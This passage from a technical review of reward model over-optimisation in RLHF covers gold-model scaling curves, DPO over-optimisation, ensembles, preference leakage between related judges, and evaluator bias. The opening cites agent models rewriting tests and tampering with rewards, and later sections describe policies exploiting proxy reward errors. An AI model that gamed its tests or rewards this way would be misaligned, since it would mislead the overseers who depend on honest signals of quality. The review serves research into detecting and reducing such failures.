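They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to plan against an evaluator, but they warned that stronger models might not follow the trends they found. That warning is more relevant now. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the typical exploits of models that act as agents.

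### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation would take many human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a gold reward model in place of human annotators.

Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

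The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the average gold score R well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) Roughly, α is how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and infer regressional Goodhart from the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The reinforcement learning formula fails for very small d, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

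They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy, and where it peaks

For best-of-n sampling, no one has to measure the KL divergence. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. A single random response has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n has a rank with density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence between these two distributions gives the formula mentioned earlier,

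KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The result depends only on n. It is exact if no two samples ever have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise.

For n = 16, this is about 1.8 nats, so d is about 1.35. A thousand samples give 5.9 nats, and 60,000 give 10. The distance grows slowly because each extra nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt and gains 1.25 points. The gain is 0.99 points with 16 samples and 1.16 with 60,000, and it does not fall back to zero until about 200 billion.

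With a worse reward model, for which β is 0.4, the peak gain halves to 0.63 and comes at about 12 samples, so a researcher who uses the common setting of 16 is already slightly past the peak.

Average scores change smoothly as the number of samples grows, but scores on a single prompt can change abruptly. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge". From 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34.

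### What changes the curve

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. With the policy and the data held constant, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so nearly all of the benefit came from the lower β, which slowed the decline in gold score.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and data. If so, loss on familiar pairs is somewhat useful as a warning, although it does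 not measure how well a reward model scores optimised responses.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected, though they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

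Developers use a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation, but in these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

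### The same curve with human raters

Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had found the same pattern using human judgement. They trained several summarisation policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

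Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased further, annotators' preference for the summaries fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce this result. The result is the most direct evidence that over-optimisation also occurs outside synthetic experiments, though it comes from one task and one early reward model.

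Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to optimise the word-overlap metric ROUGE. Quality peaked sooner than with any of their reward models, and at a much lower level. So over-optimisation can happen even when the evaluator isn't learned, but a better evaluator can be optimised further before quality falls.

Optimised policies can also be harder to evaluate. ROUGE agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised policies, but only about 50% of pairs from policies trained with human feedback, which is no better than guessing. The reward models still agreed with annotators on 62% of those pairs. Some of the decline may be because summaries from the better policies are closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

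### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They also tried seven settings of the penalty coefficient, to let the policies move different distances from the starting policy.

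GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. The 1-billion-parameter policy deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. Policies with a loose penalty peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

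When comparing methods, a researcher who trains DPO for one full pass over the data, a natural choice, may be testing a policy well past its peak. Training statistics may not reveal this. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implicit reward ordered preference pairs had little or no relation to its win rate.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula.

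Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to preference data that constrain the policy too little. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each training pair change relative to each other, so it does not directly constrain responses that appear in no pair. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving nearly all the probability to C, which appears in neither comparison, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

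In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to unseen responses. Real policies are more constrained because their networks share weights across responses, so we can conclude from the argument that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The fall in win rate is also based on GPT-4's judgments, not those of human annotators.

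### How much improvement the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest a policy may move. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

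σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The model treats each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution.

The bound combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean when N is large, and a policy that can move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. Substituting N = e^K gives a ceiling of σ√(2K), which explains why quality at first grows with the square root of KL divergence.

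The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, so even a method that used the data perfectly could only pick the best of those. Once the policy reaches that limit, moving it further brings no improvement.

More data therefore helps only a little. If p is constant and data is the limiting factor, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of movement.

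The researchers tested the shape of the data limit using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached with any number of responses.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √log M when the preference labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better. The experiment is good evidence that returns on data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

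Some features limit how far the result carries over. Real reward models learn about responses they have never seen from similar ones, which the theory represents only crudely, through p. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, so it can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Only someone with the gold model could locate the experiment's peaks. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting responses they had already sampled, rather than training a policy, and they did not test human preferences.

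The bound limits the gain but does not imply a decline. Once a policy's KL divergence exceeds the useful range, quality might level off or fall, depending on the proxy's errors.

### Training without a widening gap

Some training runs do not show over-optimisation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward came from a 27-billion-parameter model that estimated the probability that a response's final answer was correct, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

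Because every problem had a known answer, the researchers could compare the average reward with the true accuracy at each step. Over 100 training steps, the reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the accuracy. If the policy had been exploiting the reward model, the reward would have risen above the accuracy. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the reference answers and 72.8% after training on random rewards.

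It is less clear that calibration was the reason. When the same underlying model served as an ordinary judge, its scores were further from the truth, between 0.09 and 0.13 too low, but they did not climb away from it during training either. Other possible explanations are that training lasted only 100 steps, that the judge was far larger than the policy, and that a policy can do little to persuade a judge that a wrong final answer is right. The study also ran training only once per reward and did not train a policy against an ordinary scalar reward model. Its authors work for the company that built the judge.

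A reward can be badly inflated on unfamiliar prompts without any over-optimisation. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 while the true accuracy was 0.17. The calibration had used answers of mixed difficulty and did not carry over to much harder problems. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%, so there was no sign of growing exploitation.

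### Comparing whole curves

Methods can differ in how much they have optimised the reward even at the same KL divergence, which makes KL divergence an unreliable basis for comparing them. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and also moved it much further before quality declined. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as adopting a habit of wording, and these changes increase KL divergence without improving anything. A small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

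The mismatch is large in practice. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 samples moves a policy by 10 nats, while one of the PPO policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained moved by 250 nats. Comparing the two methods at 10 nats would mean comparing an extremely compute-intensive form of best-of-n with a PPO policy that may have barely begun to improve.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. This kind of plot works only if both methods optimise the same proxy, so it cannot be used to compare PPO with DPO.

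Comparing methods at a single checkpoint can mislead because quality may peak and then fall during training. Suppose method A peaks at a quality of 1.2 after 2,000 steps and drops to 0.9 by step 4,000, when method B has levelled off at 1.0. A comparison at step 4,000 favours B, although A produced the better policy. It is fairer to score several checkpoints or settings of each method with an evaluator not used in training, and show the whole curves. If the researcher then picks each method's best checkpoint, the final comparison should use different prompts, because the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be partly due to luck.

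Averages at each checkpoint can also hide prompts on which quality fell. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tracked individual prompts between checkpoints of small policies, about the size of GPT-2, and counted cases in which the proxy score rose while an LLM judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, such cases occurred even though the averages did not show this pattern. In the most aggressive PPO setting, the proxy score rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of 256 changes, both rose in 26, both fell in 27, and the proxy score fell while the judge's rose in 30. But the evidence that these cases reflect exploitation is weak, because unrelated random fluctuations in the two scores would give similar counts.

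The published curves also don't cover unfamiliar prompts, because Gao, Stiennon, Rafailov, Aouad and their colleagues all measured over-optimisation on prompts from the same source as the training data. If a reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, quality probably starts to fall after less optimisation, so a checkpoint near peak quality on familiar prompts could be past the peak on unfamiliar ones.

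### When the gold standard is itself a model

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but a high gold score does not guarantee human approval. Gao and colleagues built their gold and proxy models from the same GPT-3 family, and acknowledge that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring to real settings. If both models overrate the same kind of response, the gold score will not drop when the policy learns to produce it, and the experiment will understate the loss of quality. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, though different families can still share biases.

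The design also leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want. A response that merely looks correct may win a human comparison, and a gold model trained on such comparisons would score it as an improvement.

Strong optimisation can produce unusual text that the gold model itself then has to score. In the riddle example, the answer with the highest proxy score among 30,000 samples was about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge".

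## When errors in the evaluator change the ranking of methods

An evaluator can overrate responses and still rank alignment methods correctly, provided it overrates every method's responses by the same amount. A method's measured average is its true average plus the evaluator's average error on its responses. Subtracting one method's average from another's gives

measured difference = true difference + differential bias,

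where the differential bias is the evaluator's average error on the first method minus its average error on the second. Equal errors cancel. Unequal errors distort the comparison, and they reverse the ranking when the differential bias is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and a proxy both compare the responses of methods A and B with those of the same reference policy. The proxy overrates A by 2 points on familiar prompts and by 8 points on new ones, but makes no net error on B.

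| | Human win rate, familiar prompts | Proxy win rate, familiar prompts | Human win rate, new prompts | Proxy win rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 50% | 58% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| A minus B | +5 | +7 | −2 | +6 |

On familiar prompts, the proxy overstates A's lead but ranks the two methods correctly. On new prompts, people prefer B by 2 points, but the proxy's differential bias of 8 points turns this into a 6-point lead for A. A researcher who checked the proxy against people only on familiar prompts would have found it accurate to within 2 points.

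The proxy also understates how poorly A generalises. On new prompts, A loses 10 points when scored by humans but only 4 when scored by the proxy. B loses 3 points in both cases, so under the proxy the two methods appear to generalise about equally well.

Collecting more prompts doesn't correct the ranking. With 800 new prompts per method, the 6-point lead has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points, which makes the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

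High pairwise accuracy doesn't prevent this either. The proxy could produce these numbers by judging 92% of A's comparisons correctly on new prompts and all of B's, as long as every mistake favours A. A much less accurate evaluator that gets 35% of its verdicts wrong at random, whichever method wrote the response, would give A a win rate of 50% and B a win rate of 50.6%. Random mistakes pull both win rates towards 50%, so the gap almost disappears, but the order is still right. But a researcher would need more than 50,000 prompts per method to detect so small a gap.

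### Errors shared with the training reward model

The evaluator's errors affect methods unequally mainly when the evaluator is related to one of them. If a method optimised its policy against a reward model that shares training data, a base model or a label source with the evaluator, that reward model and the evaluator probably share some mistakes. The evaluator will then overrate some of the responses that the policy was trained to produce. A rival method that used no reward model, or an unrelated one, does not get this advantage.

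In the earlier example of best-of-16 sampling, the training reward model scored the chosen response 2.5 points above average, with half of that from quality and half from error. An evaluator with unrelated errors would on average score it 1.25 points above the mean, which is its true quality. If the evaluator's errors instead have the same spread as the reward model's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would on average repeat half of the selected error and score the response about 1.9 points above the mean.

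Eisenstein and colleagues measured one example, using reward models they had trained with different random seeds. For each Reddit post, one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models then scored its choice. The table gives the results for models with 3 billion parameters.

| Evaluating reward model | Score of an average summary | Score of the chosen summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
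| The model that made the choice | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Same pretraining run, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Different pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The measured gain is 17% larger when the evaluator comes from the same pretraining run as the reward model that picks the responses than when it comes from a different run. On the dialogue task, with the best of 32 responses, the difference was 10%. A rival method with a gain of 1.8 would lose to best-of-64 under the same-run evaluator and beat it under the different-run one. Even the lowest measured gain is probably inflated, because all of these reward models were trained on the same human comparisons.

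Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can also overestimate a policy's quality when it is trained on the same preference data as the policy's reward model. They scored their RLHF policies with a larger reward model trained on that data and with PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on it. Win rates fell more clearly under PaLM-2 as policies moved away from their starting point. PaLM-2 has biases of its own, so its judgments are not ground truth either. On the dialogue task, the policies were small PaLM-2 models, which PaLM-2 might favour, but the reference policy was too, so any such bias would largely cancel.

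Splitting the preference data is a partial remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons, used one for RLHF and scored the policy with the other. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point. Both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate the problem.

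### Ensembles and the errors they miss

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should reduce the overall error. An ensemble scores each response with every model and aggregates the scores, for example by averaging them.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models in a synthetic experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement among annotators. The members of each ensemble shared a base model and training data and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which determined the initial scoring head and the order of the data.

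They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five, which penalises responses on which the members disagree

With best-of-n sampling, the two conservative rules showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples. For proxies with 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The plain mean still over-optimised with noisy labels. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its final policy was noticeably worse.

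Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human comparisons and built two kinds of ensemble, also with five members. One kind varied only the fine-tuning seed, while the other varied the pretraining seed, which required pretraining five models from scratch. In the best-of-64 summarisation test, the average single reward model had a win rate of 85.3%, the fine-tuning ensemble 87.3% and the pretraining ensemble 90.0%. The evaluator for these win rates was the larger reward model trained on the same data, but ensembles also beat single models when PaLM-2 was the evaluator.

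Neither kind of ensemble corrected errors that all its members shared. After RLHF on the dialogue task, about half of the responses were in list format, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from three of its five members. In the training data, the share was about 8% among both preferred and rejected responses. On the summarisation task, the policy trained with the ensemble produced summaries twice as long as before. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members' scores differ usefully on borderline responses like those in the training data, but that the members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from those data.

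The difference between the two papers may come partly from their designs. In a synthetic experiment, the gold model is right by definition, so any odd preference it passes on to every member doesn't count as an error. In human data, a habit that annotators reward slightly can become a strong preference in every reward model. The section "What reward models overvalue and overlook" covers such habits.

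Ensembles that need less computation probably share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several such designs, including one network with several scoring heads and a single model made by averaging the weights of several reward models. They save computation by sharing most of a network or starting from a common one, the kind of similarity that weakened the fine-tuning ensembles. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore only weak evidence that a score is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to distrust it.

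### Preference leakage from related language models

An LLM judge can be related to the policy it evaluates even if that policy was trained without a reward model. Many developers train on responses written by a strong language model and then use that model, or a closely related one, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the resulting bias.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Fine-tuning a copy of the same small pretrained model on each set of responses produced three students that differed only in their teacher. Each teacher then judged the students against each other on two public benchmarks.

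Their leakage score compares two students, using their two teachers as judges. For each student, it subtracts the average of the win rates from both teachers from the win rate given by the student's own teacher, then expresses the difference as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of the two students' percentages. Suppose two students are equally good, and each wins 62% of the time with its own teacher and 38% with the other. The average win rate is 50%, the difference is 12 points, and the score is 24%. The two teachers then rank the students in opposite orders.

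The score was 23.6% for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for students of Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B showed a similar pattern. The score can't detect a bias that both judges share, so GPT-4o and Llama may have a low score because they prefer similar writing, not because they are unbiased.

Li and colleagues then used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to vary how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training responses.

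| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and writer are the same model | 23.6% |
| Writer is a model fine-tuned on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Switching to a different model from the same series removed more than half of the bias, but not all of it. The last row is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and its Gemini counterpart are weaker judges, whose random mistakes would also lower the score.

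The bias also depended on the alignment method. The score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, 5.2% after DPO on the teacher's choices, and −2.7% when the model was shown four of the teacher's responses as examples, with no training. A researcher who compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO, using GPT-4o both as the source of the data and as the judge, would therefore probably overrate supervised fine-tuning. The DPO loss may not be the reason for the lower score. The teacher in that experiment chose between responses but wrote none of them, so the student had less of its style to copy.

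Much of the bias does seem to come from style. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format had nearly the same effect. This test used a newer Gemini judge, so its baseline differs. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written a response was right 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises the text is therefore not a good test for leakage.

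Evidence from public rankings is much weaker. Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on LMArena. Such a small difference across three models is not enough to establish leakage, and the two rankings also differ in other ways.

### What a second evaluator adds

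A second evaluator is most useful when it differs from the training reward model in pretraining, preference data and source of labels. A different architecture or developer is not enough. For example, a Llama reward model trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels still has the same source of labels as a GPT-4 judge.

Suppose two evaluators each put a given pair of methods in the wrong order 20% of the time. When they agree on the order, it is wrong about 6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second evaluator adds no information. Most real pairs of evaluators are probably between these two cases.

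Using an evaluator unrelated to the training reward model removes only the bias that comes from errors the two would share. Such an evaluator can still favour one method because it gives long responses higher scores, or because the other method's responses are unlike those it was trained on. When two evaluators disagree about the order of two methods, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A majority vote among several evaluators is no more reliable if most of them are related models.

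Researchers can also make the evaluator's relationship to training the same for both methods. If A and B optimise against the same reward model to a similar extent, an evaluator related to that model may overrate both by similar amounts. This doesn't work when only one method uses a reward model. Even when both use the same one, the method that exploits the reward model's errors more will gain more in the evaluator's scores.

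### Benchmark accuracy and the quality of trained policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that the standard practice of measuring a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of preferences left open whether that accuracy predicts performance in use. This matters for researchers who might choose among the many available reward models by benchmark accuracy.

The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and see how good the policy becomes, but doing so routinely is too expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore built PPE, a benchmark that measures reward models by 12 metrics in 12 domains. To find out which metrics were informative, they ran RLHF with different reward models and had users of a public platform compare the resulting policies. Studies in this literature rarely use human preferences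 to judge the trained policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward model accuracy, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks.

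RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses from one policy on seven other benchmarks. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the quality of their choices (0.87). However, the models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, and most of the seven benchmarks reward correct answers, as RewardBench 2 does.

A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still predict people's preferences poorly. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1 and 78.4 on RewardBench 2, both among the top six. But in *DualEval*, a model of that name and size was barely better than guessing on users' coding comparisons.

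The correlation was also much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they had a different base model from the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

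### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough for training. Policy gradient methods such as PPO also need a sufficient spread between the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt, which accuracy doesn't measure. Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between the scores and their mean.

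Suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true qualities are 0, 0.9 and 1. Two reward models have scores that range from −1 to 1 overall. The first scores these responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the correct order. The second scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, so it orders one of the three pairs wrongly. A simple policy gradient would initially raise the true quality about 60 times faster with the second model, because that model scores the bad response far below the two good ones. The first model would lead to the better policy with enough training, because it ranks the best response highest, but few developers could train for that long.

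Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Some of the proofs use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and all assume exact gradients. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and in some of them training on a proxy produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

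Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because it is computed over the responses the policy is likely to give. The same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's responses and nearly identical rewards to another's, so no single reward model is best for training every policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that ranking accuracy counts every reward error as harmful, although errors affect policy optimisation in different ways.

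### Similar accuracy, different policies

Two studies of generative reward models found that a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict how training will go. The first, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

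Lai and colleagues attribute this to spurious correctness, the share of a reward model's correct verdicts that it justifies with the wrong reasons. For example, a model may correctly prefer a sympathetic response but give the response's bullet points as the reason.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
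| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Two reward models are too few to show that spurious correctness caused the collapse, since they also differ in other ways. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention in which they trained reward models to match a reference explanation as well as the right verdict. For the 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 29.2%, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone, and accuracy was almost the same. They report that policies trained with such reward models improved in all four areas.

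The measure of spurious correctness also has the problem of related evaluators, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them, and was one of the models tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness, 1.6% to 5.6%, perhaps partly because it was comparing its own reasons with its own explanations.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used creative writing to compare judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on pairs of Reddit stories and their vote counts, labelled the data for smaller judges and later rated the policies, which the researchers trained with online DPO. In online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, a judge picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy.

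At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the immediate-answer judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate-answer judge reached a higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Training a judge for longer could also make it more accurate but less useful for training policies. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

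These policy ratings may also suffer from differential bias. The gold judge answers immediately, as do the judges that appeared to train better policies, and all the judges are Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies from two of the eight settings. It preferred those trained with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the responses from the policy trained with the immediate-answer judge began with the same line, yet the policy was still rated highly. The result is evidence that a more accurate judge can train a policy that a fixed evaluator rates lower. It is weaker evidence that people would prefer the same policies as the evaluator.

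### Direct tests of ranking finished policies

Most of this research is about whether a reward model is a good training signal, which is a different question from whether it ranks finished policies correctly. Low reward variance, for example, slows training but has little effect on an evaluation. The accurate reward model with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would give the same win rates as one with scores ten times further apart. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model trains a policy better when the two have the same base model, but an evaluator can be less fair if it is closely related to one method's training.

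A reward model that fails in training might still rank finished policies well. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a few serious errors can ruin the policy. Evaluation doesn't change the policies, so these errors can change the ranking only if they affect one method's responses more than another's. Conversely, a reward model that trains a policy well can give biased scores when used to evaluate it.

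Choosing among one policy's responses, as in the best-of-16 test with 113 reward models, is closer to evaluation, but it doesn't require fair comparisons between policies. If a reward model adds half a point to everything one policy writes, it still picks the same best response from that policy, but it may rank the policy differently against a rival.

A direct test of an evaluator compares its ranking of finished models with a human ranking. Li and colleagues cite such a test for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts scored by an LLM judge. The benchmark's ranking of models had a 96.7% rank correlation with the ranking from human votes on LMArena's hard prompts. This is good evidence that a judge can tell strong models from weak ones.

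A high rank correlation with a public leaderboard is weaker evidence that an evaluator can rank alignment methods, because the models on a leaderboard differ greatly in quality, while different methods applied to the same base model often differ by a few points. Suppose an evaluator ranks 20 models and swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It would get ten close comparisons wrong, but its rank correlation with the correct order would still be 98.5%.

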